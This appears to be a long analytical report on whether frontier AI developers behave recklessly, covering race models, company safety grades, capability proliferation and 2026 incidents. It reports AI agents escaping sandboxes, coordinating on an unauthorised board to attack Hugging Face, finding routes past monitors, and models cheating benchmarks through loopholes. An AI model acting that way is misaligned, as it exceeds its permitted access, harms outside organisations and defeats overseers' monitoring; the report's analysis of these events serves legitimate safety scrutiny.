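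*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) comes closer to testing self-selection. Players in an experiment chose whether to enter a market that could reward only a few of them. Some rounds ranked entrants by chance, and others by their skill at a quiz or puzzles. More players entered when skill mattered, and entrants earned less on average. The effect was stronger among people who had volunteered knowing that the experiment would reward skill, apparently because they overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

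Expertise offers limited protection against misjudging risk. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) collected political forecasts from 284 specialists over many years. Events they had called impossible happened roughly 15% of the time. Engineers can often test a design before relying on it, but judging whether a new kind of AI will seek power may be more like political forecasting.

None of these studies examined AI developers, so applying their findings on small businesses and quizzes to frontier AI is an inference. The leaders' public estimates of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe also count against the idea that they are optimistic about AI in general. The estimates fit better with optimism about their own companies. The business owners thought their own company was more likely to succeed than others like it, and an AI developer could similarly believe that the industry is dangerous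 but that their own company is the exception.

Departures may add to the effect, because when worried employees resign, the people who remain are on average more comfortable with the company's plans. But not everyone who stays is an optimist. According to SMARTmania, Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risk. That is a good reason for a safety researcher to stay, but nearly anyone at a frontier developer could find some version of it persuasive.

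### Deploying before a less careful rival

A developer that thinks it is safer than its competitors has a further reason to move quickly. Suppose it believes that its own system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a rival's would have a 40% chance. If the rival will certainly deploy unless the developer deploys first, going first halves the risk, so even someone who cared only about human survival could choose to do it.

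The conclusion depends on what the rival would do. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival will deploy, waiting carries the same 20% risk as going first. If the rival will deploy even if the developer goes first, going first raises the risk to 52%, which is the chance that at least one of the two systems causes a catastrophe, assuming they fail independently.

Rivals may race even when their systems are equally dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two competitors in a race where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts both. In the full model they choose when to deploy, but a simpler example with a single decision shows the main idea. Suppose winning is worth 100, each competitor loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and whoever deploys has a 20% chance of causing one. The first to deploy can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, a loss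 of 120. The second gets no prize but faces the same risk, so it can expect to lose 200. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather go first than come second.

Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change that preference. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the first company would expect to lose 1,920 and the second 2,000. The gap is still 80, because the catastrophe adds the same expected loss to both sides. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe becomes more damaging.

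The cancellation holds only if each company is sure that the other will deploy. A company in the example that thinks its rival might hold back should go first only if it puts the chance of the rival deploying above 60%. With the larger catastrophe, that threshold rises to 96%, so a worse catastrophe does discourage racing when the rival's plans are uncertain. This helps explain the more hopeful result of an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan explains that the competitors in their model choose whether to race at all, whereas those in Tan's are already racing and assume the others will accelerate.

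These models describe how rational competitors would act under certain assumptions, which real AI companies may not meet. For example, a second-place developer may still make a good profit, and companies can watch, talk to and imitate each other. Irving argues that AI companies overestimate how much their situation is a pure coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own. A company that wrongly expects its rivals to race may help cause a race.

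Developers can easily believe that a rival is less careful than they are, and the belief is hard to check because outsiders see a competitor's products and accidents but little of its internal testing. Two developers can each sincerely believe they are the safer one and rush to deploy first for the sake of humanity, even though at least one of them is wrong.

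## How careful have AI developers been so far?

A developer can rarely prove that it is more careful than its rivals, because most of the evidence stays inside the company. Some of it came out in 2026. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into computers outside the companies that were testing or training them. Leading developers also weakened their promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous, though two of them slowed down later in the year.

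These events are evidence about p, the chance that a given developer would deploy a system that a careful assessor would hold back. Some suggest overconfidence, carelessness or deliberate risk-taking, but in others companies accepted delays to reduce a danger.

### Agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep software away from real systems, and each agent was supposed to work alone. But METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face described earlier.

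The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The sandbox didn't hold, and nobody at OpenAI noticed in time. The sandbox failure could be an honest misjudgement of a difficult technical problem, but the failure to notice looks more like carelessness, especially since OpenAI had described the danger in advance. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by an American non-profit, OpenAI wrote that a model with strong hacking skills and a tendency to escape or to sabotage research "could plausibly succeed". It said it was speeding up work on safeguards, and that another AI model was already monitoring its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning. That monitoring covered "all standard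 internal coding agent deployments", which may not have included a hacking test.

OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more widely. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these cases may have been minor, but there are enough of them to suggest that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated.

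A second escape followed on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening its research environments before restarting its largest training run on 28 August. This is the clearest sign of overconfidence in OpenAI's record, because the company had just examined its defences and judged them good enough to resume. OpenAI reacted much faster this time, stopping the affected run and pausing other training the same day.

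During that pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a review from earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

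Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests that were set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Malicious code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. The first disclosure came at least three months after the earliest test, and Anthropic may have known about the problem for some of that time.

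The index's reviewers also mention an incident at Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, in which agents acted without permission. They thought the company handled it properly.

At least some of these failures came from ordinary mistakes in setting up a test or a network. These mistakes are more like the missing filter at Sverdlovsk than the physics error at Castle Bravo. They are easier to fix, but it is worrying that companies made them while testing how well AI systems could attack computers, when the need for a secure boundary was obvious.

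As far as anyone knows, none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. A careful assessor might have demanded better sandboxes without concluding that the tests could devastate civilization. The incidents are evidence of careless habits, so they are only indirect evidence of how a company would treat a far more dangerous system.

### Danger without a release

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the model that escaped in July was unreleased. It still harmed another company, so a developer can be reckless with a system it never releases.

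*AI Behind Closed Doors* calls a developer's in-house use of its own AI systems internal deployment. Developers will have the most advanced systems in-house first, and may never release some of them. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers these companies have, so a system that can do their jobs helps its owner build the next one sooner. The owner may prefer not to sell such a system to competitors, and may give it wider permissions and fewer safeguards than a public product would have.

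In the primer's worst case, a company unknowingly uses a scheming system to do AI research or to replace its safety researchers. The system could then gain access to computing power and influence over its successors while appearing to do useful work. Most of the harm would be under way before the company decided whether to release the system.

Governments have long regulated what laboratories do with dangerous pathogens on their own premises, but it is less clear whether the rules for AI cover what developers do with their systems internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use.

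Company practice is uneven too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside experts finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI also runs its own tests, but outside testing is meant to catch what a company's own staff overlook. Another company in the survey has formal rules for managing the risks of internal use, though they are less strict than its rules for release.

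Anthropic has started to assess the risks of training and using models internally, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it for research on its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's trial period is shorter, perhaps because a company that waits alone loses ground to those that don't.

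### What leaders say about the odds

The heads of four AI companies have continued to build more capable systems while acknowledging that AI could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that things go catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, among the highest estimates from the head of an AI company. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the risk "non-zero" without giving a figure. In 2023 Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

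Under the previous section's decision rule, a developer who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe should go ahead only if a catastrophe would be less than nine times as bad as success would be good. At 25%, the limit is three times. Many people would say losing civilization is far worse than that. But under Bostrom's simplest model, in which success adds centuries to every life, going ahead would still be the better choice.

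But these leaders were estimating the risk from AI in general, and a company decides only whether to take part. Suppose the chance of extinction would be 20% without a certain company. If the company's example improved safety elsewhere and reduced the chance to 19%, taking part would save an expected 80 million lives. If the company sped up the race and raised the chance to 21%, taking part would cause an expected 80 million deaths. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so a leader can sincerely believe either, and has a strong financial reason to believe that taking part reduces the risk.

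In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that building AI "too fast is reckless", but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and, when necessary, hold back their systems.

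This is a reasonable objection to treating any single percentage as fixed, but a developer must still decide how much risk to accept after taking every available precaution. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Outsiders could hold Anthropic to that promise only if they knew how much risk it considers unsafe.

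Amodei also argues that a careful company can improve the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but thinks the strategy as a whole may do more harm than good. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence by racing itself, and that it could set the same example on safety from second place. He grants that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when this is to its own disadvantage.

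Both effects are plausible, and neither side has measured which is larger. The public statements do show that several leaders have considered the possibility of catastrophe and decided to go on, so they are not careless in the sense used here. It remains unclear whether they are gambling recklessly or, as they believe, making the world safer than it would be without them.

### The promise to pause

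Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 removed it in February 2026. The company now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Semafor reported at the time of the change that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

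The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows it to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, put it more strongly on the Future of Life Institute's website. He said companies had once promised to release systems only with suitable safeguards and were now "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This goes somewhat further than the revised policies, which allow a company to continue without adequate safeguards but don't commit it to doing so.

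Even so, this is stronger evidence of a willingness to gamble than a chief executive's estimate in an interview, because the companies had considered that their safeguards might fall short and chose to keep the option of proceeding.

The best defence of the change is the earlier argument for deploying before a less careful rival. If that argument holds, keeping a pledge to pause regardless of the competition would make the world more dangerous. The argument fails if the rival is far behind or would have paused too.

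The conditions can also prevent a pause that everyone would accept, because if each of two companies will stop only after the other has stopped, neither will stop. The public calls for restraint in the first half of 2026 had this weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed an option to slow down or pause, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. But their proposals required well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

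### Pauses, delays and outside evaluators

Within months, two companies did slow down without waiting for a general agreement.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for most of it, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
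| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next advanced model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. The September pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had repaired the flaws exposed by its own agents' attacks.

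Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The model was finished and had a release date, and rivals were selling strong models at the time. But by early December thezvi was reviewing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #197*, so the decision delayed OpenAI by perhaps two months.

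OpenAI's August and September pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year. Losing that much time is a real sacrifice in a close race, but it is small compared with the years of delay that are sometimes optimal in Bostrom's model. Both pauses followed an escape, so they show that OpenAI will stop after a visible failure, which is less reassuring than stopping before one.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January so that it could improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to InfoCom. Dozens of technical staff have moved to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to join them. Anthropic may also have hoped to improve its reputation, since it was preparing to sell shares to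 the public and announced the delay in an essay that promoted its proposals for legislation.

In the earlier model of ten developers, near misses reduced the risk because one alarming failure would make everyone stop. In 2026, the companies whose agents had escaped paused parts of their work for a few weeks, but there was no general halt. Near misses therefore probably reduce the risk less than they do in the model.

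In September, Amodei also committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who have about the same access as employees. They had started work by the end of November. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and the company has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator. These evaluators could correct an important weakness in the present system, which is that companies decide what outsiders may test and when. The review by METR and Redwood suggests that outsiders with good access can find faults the company has missed.

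An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault cannot necessarily stop the company from going ahead. Amodei's legislative proposals would give the government that power in some circumstances, but until something like them becomes law, the company makes the final decision.

### Grades for nine companies

Most of the known incidents and examples of restraint involve OpenAI or Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute compared them with other developers by asking seven outside experts in AI and its governance to grade nine companies in July 2026. The reviewers used 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, whistleblower protection and preparation for extreme risks. The institute gathered evidence until 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey. The reviewers graded each area against a fixed standard, so a company couldn't do well merely by being better than its competitors.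 A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

| Company | Based in | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
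| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The last column matters most here, because it covers a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. The leaders' advantage is much smaller there than in the overall grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better than the rest mainly because they have published relevant research and supported outside researchers. The reviewers found none of the three had an explicit safety strategy, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

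xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It has published a safety framework, but reviewers found no procedure that connects a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about deployment. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no data on whether its models can do AI research. This is close to the definition of a careless actor. xAI did not answer the survey, which it had done for previous editions, so it may have some safeguards that the reviewers didn't know about.

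None of the three Chinese companies has published its own safety framework. The reviewers thought that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation, and described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity". Z.ai answered the survey, reported a safety team of more than ten people and said that it had an internal plan for controlling very advanced AI, which it had not published because the field was changing so quickly. Alibaba disclosed more than the other two about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek received no praise. Relying on regulation is not always careless, however, because a company that follows strict rules could be safer than one with an eloquent policy that it is free to change.

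Mistral came last, and the reviewers said that its leaders play down or even dismiss the risks of frontier AI. If the leaders are wrong, they are overconfident. Mistral replied that the index doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company publishes open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter, while the top three companies mostly keep theirs closed.

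The scores have other limitations. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A company could reasonably reject the ban and still be careful. The grades also predate the escapes in July and September and the pauses that followed.

Tests of the models themselves provide a partial check. In December the safety company Gray Swan published results from 17 benchmarks, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises. One measured how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8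 Flash, and open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst. This kind of misbehaviour is relevant because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to beat a test.

The ranking changes with the test. Two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing, with attacks succeeding less than 3% of the time. A company can be careful about one danger and neglect another. Low rates of cheating also don't prove that a model is aligned, since a scheming system would avoid cheating where it might be caught.

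The earlier illustration gave each of ten developers a 30% chance of being reckless. Three of the nine companies in the index failed overall, a similar proportion. Six failed on existential safety, and all nine did if a D counts as a failure. None of these proportions is a real estimate of p, because a poor grade for preparation doesn't mean that a company would deploy a system despite a serious warning. But they do suggest that 30% is not an exaggerated guess. The companies that failed overall were not the leaders in capability, which lowers the immediate danger but may not do so for long.

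### Why the record may mislead

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but as with the absence of nuclear war, that is only weak evidence that the risk has been small. It also means that nobody has seen how AI developers behave when they have strong evidence that a particular system could kill many people.

Companies that disclose more also look worse in the public record. Suppose one developer has ten incidents and reports nine, while another has 30 and reports three. The second would appear three times as safe despite having had three times as many incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic looked for unauthorised activity and published what they found. A company that doesn't monitor its agents might never learn that they had escaped. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports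 are true.

Developers might become more careful as the danger becomes more obvious. A badly configured test can seem minor when the worst likely result is an embarrassing intrusion, and people who are careless with such tests might behave differently if their own lives were obviously at stake. OpenAI's faster response in September suggests that companies can learn from experience, though two incidents are too few to establish a trend.

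More capable systems will also be worth more money, and a company that is behind will have more to lose by stopping. The danger may not be obvious. OpenAI could pause in September because it saw the escape, but in July it identified its own agents only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

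## Who can build or obtain such an AI, now and later?

OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the record of 2026 partly because so few companies can train the most advanced AI. As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet built a misaligned system that could devastate civilization, so these companies are only the most likely to do it first. Small firms and private individuals could later gain the ability too, and if the group with that ability grows large enough, some of its members will probably want to cause destruction.

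### Five companies and their followers

*AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, lists the five largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (called xAI in other sources). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* counts six leading AI firms in China, which together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. That makes 11 companies that are at the frontier or might reach it soon, close to the ten developers in the earlier illustrations.

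Staying at the frontier has become extremely expensive. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than they earn in profit and possibly more than they can raise by themselves.

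Companies that follow the leading AI developers can spend much less on computing. OpenAI spends about ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Epoch AI examined all three and found that the final training run of a model takes only a small share of each company's research computing, while much of the rest goes to experiments. OpenAI has to find out for itself which ideas work at large scale, but a follower can learn from publications and rumours or train on the output of leading models.

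A newcomer with enough money or political power could also get the chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the five frontier developers had between 35% and 50% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, recommendation systems and other uses, and a government or a large technology company could redirect some of it.

### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models let people obtain a capable AI without training one. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap on its index, which combines many tests, was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months, so open models don't seem to be closing the gap overall.

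The lag between frontier and open-weight models is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a hacking lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

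These figures are rough. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That put it above GPT-5, then eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released the same week. These figures also count the lag from a closed model's release, and its developer may have used it in-house for months before that.

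Training a model of a given ability also takes less computation over time. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored two points lower. However, the computation figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models.

Looking at a longer period, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a result that takes a $1 billion training run today would cost about $5.5 million in five years, even if chips became no cheaper. It would cost about $50 million at the slowest rate and $250,000 at the fastest. The estimate is based on language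 models up to 2023, and the trend could slow.

Researchers also expect the number of large models to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects that the number above 10^26 will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. One company can train dozens of models, so the number of developers will be much smaller. The frontier will have advanced by then, but if 10^26 operations are enough to train a dangerous system, developers behind the frontier could still build one.

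Theft could give more people such an AI even if training costs don't fall. Anyone who copies a model's weights (its parameters) gets the trained model without paying for the training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack them, including hacking and bribing employees. States have the best chance of succeeding. A state that stole a model would probably want to use it rather than destroy the world with it, but it might know less than the developer about the model's faults. If a thief published the weights, the model would become open-weight whatever its developer had intended.

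### Why high costs stop destroyers but not optimists

Very few people could pay for a frontier AI company out of their own fortune. At Anthropic's present rate, $50 billion would cover only 15 months of computing. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) uses a list of billionaires to count who could finance a biological weapon at different prices. About two dozen people and families had at least $50 billion, 228 had at least $10 billion and 2,755 had at least $1 billion. If one person in a million is a destroyer, the chance that the richest two dozen include one is about one in 40,000, and the chance for all 2,755 is about one in 360.

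Most destroyers would therefore need investors and hundreds of skilled colleagues. Few people would knowingly help end civilization, so the founder would have to deceive nearly all of them. Most of Aum Shinrikyo's followers knew nothing about its weapons. Deception may be easier with AI than with a bomb, because much of the work is the same whether the founder wants to cure diseases or kill everyone. But the founder would have to run a competitive company for years while hiding its purpose, and destroyers who could do this must be extremely rare. Joining an existing company and misusing its systems would be easier.

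Unlike destroyers, optimists can offer investors a profit and recruits interesting work without lying about their goals. About half the AI researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk of extinction or a similar outcome below 10%, so a founder who thinks the danger is small can find plenty of colleagues who agree. Founders who believe the risk is high can raise money too, as Amodei has. The need for capital may therefore exclude almost every destroyer while leaving the proportion of reckless developers unchanged, or even raising it.

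As costs fall, the need for money and collaborators screens out fewer reckless or apocalyptic actors. If training a dangerous system took $5 million instead of billions, one person could pay for it and might need only a handful of colleagues. With an open-weight model, that person might be able to work alone.

### After a cautious pioneer

Bostrom thinks that greater caution by the decisive actor could help protect civilization from technologies that might devastate it by accident. It could help only if "an onrush of incautious actors" did not follow with the same technology, or if something else had stabilised the world in the meantime.

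Suppose that the first developer to reach a dangerous capability holds back, and that each follower has an independent 30% chance of being reckless. With four followers, there is a 24% chance that all of them are careful. With 50, the chance is less than one in 50 million. Someone will then almost certainly take the risk, and the first developer's restraint mainly affects who takes it and when.

The first developer to build such an AI may not have long before others match it. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 totaled about 25 days, well under the four months by which open-weight models lag. If a developer held back a finished system for a year and open-weight models kept to that lag, they would match it after four months. They might take longer, because followers learn a lot from what leaders release and would have less to copy if the developer kept both its system and its methods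 secret.

The delay is useful if others use it to prepare. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Preparing for misalignment is much harder. A software company can patch a known flaw in four months, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to align a more capable AI.

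### Would a superintelligence be just one more dangerous actor?

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks people worry too much about superintelligence and too little about people who might destroy civilization. He points out that an AI can do harm only through something it can reach, such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology or persuasive words, all of which people already control. A superintelligence would therefore add one more member to the group that can already end civilization, which makes little difference if the group is large.

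His model is a version of the earlier formula that runs over time. N is the number of actors able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, which combines the willingness to act with the chance of success. Civilization survives a year with probability (1 − P)^N, and y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting this to one half gives the median lifetime of civilization in years:

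ln(0.5) / [N × ln(1 − P)]

With 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years. If a superintelligence with the same annual chance becomes the 3,001st actor, the median falls by 28 days. If 30,000 biologists already have the ability, the median is 23 years and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of actors.

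The result assumes that the AI is no more likely to end civilization than a biologist is. Sotos acknowledges this assumption and tests it. He shows that an actor with 100 times the usual yearly chance of ending civilization counts as about 100 ordinary actors, so adding such an AI would only raise the number from 3,000 to 3,100. He then considers an AI with a 5% chance per year, which is equivalent to 50,000 people. By his formula, adding it to the 3,000 biologists would cut the median lifetime from 231 years to about 13.

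Another of his examples shows the same effect with people. If 2,755 rich people or families each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 251 years, but if just one of them has a 15% chance, it falls to 4.2 years. The arithmetic would be the same for an AI, so the model gives no reason to ignore superintelligence unless we have some other reason to think its P is low. A misaligned system that could disempower people, and would benefit from doing so, could have a far higher P than almost any biologist.

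Sotos replies that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more probable than murderous software. He wrote this in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and it is less obvious now which threat is nearer or more probable. His figures for the human threat may also be too high. About 180,000 people published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilization, civilization's median lifetime would be 3.8 years. If this had been true since 2015, civilization would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until 2026. Civilization may have been lucky, but it seems more likely that far fewer people are able or want to create such a plague.

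An annual rate of one in a million adds up to one person in 25,000 over a 40-year career. By comparison, Bostrom's figure for the share of people who would destroy a city is more than one in a million. Sotos thinks the annual rate is probably too low for people with the necessary knowledge, but he offers no evidence.

An additional actor matters much more if few people can end civilization today. With ten capable biologists, civilization's median lifetime would be about 69,000 years, and even an AI no more likely to act than any one of them would shorten it by about 6,300 years. If no biologists were capable, all of the risk would come from the AI.

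Two of his arguments hold up better. The first is that the more risk people already pose, the less a superintelligence can add. If people had a 99% chance of ending civilization within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point in that time. The second is that software that excels at biology and little else should arrive no later than a superintelligence, and probably earlier, because a superintelligence would by definition excel at biology too. People could misuse that software before any AI could take over, which would make destroyers the more urgent danger even if they were not the greater one in the long run.

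### What if alignment works?

In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) assumes that superintelligence will be enormously powerful. He argues that the fundamental danger is this power, whether people or the AI wield it. Even if people could control the AI perfectly, the question of who controls it would remain.

Nielsen's example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus. The developer may have trained the system to refuse, but Nielsen thinks such safeguards are unstable and "ripe for proliferation". People disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous to share. Armies and some open-source groups won't accept the limits of a consumer product. The methods used to make a system refuse can also be used to make one comply. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far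 more helpful with dangerous biology.

Nielsen also thinks much alignment research makes matters worse. Training with human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, and that success helped start the current AI race. He argues that alignment researchers make AI easier to sell, which brings forward the day when many people can use it destructively. He says he is not dismissing the danger of losing control of an AI, and that keeping control may well be desirable.

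His argument applies most strongly once alignment is solved. Until then, a cultist can't rely on the AI to carry out the plan, and a company that deploys it with good intentions may still cause a catastrophe. Solving alignment would make reckless deployments much less likely to end in catastrophe, but it would give destroyers a more dependable weapon. If 30% of capable actors are reckless, one in a million is a destroyer, and destroyers succeed half the time, destroyers become the greater danger only when a reckless deployment has less than about a one-in-600,000 chance of catastrophe. That is far below the 10% in the earlier illustrations, and no developer can show that its systems are anywhere near that safe.

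The threshold is based on the assumptions that systems fail independently and that both groups have the same access. It also leaves out defenders, who would have aligned AI too. Nielsen considers this the best objection to his view. Governments could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and use AI to detect attacks. He expects these measures to work well in the short term, but doubts that institutions would keep up with a sudden jump in capability. To show how badly experts can misjudge such a jump, he cites Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off.

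Nielsen's criticism of alignment research is harder to test. ChatGPT's success shows that safety methods can speed up the industry, but not by how much, or whether a less polite chatbot would have started the same race a year later. If alignment is necessary for survival, as he seems to accept it might be, some acceleration could be justified.

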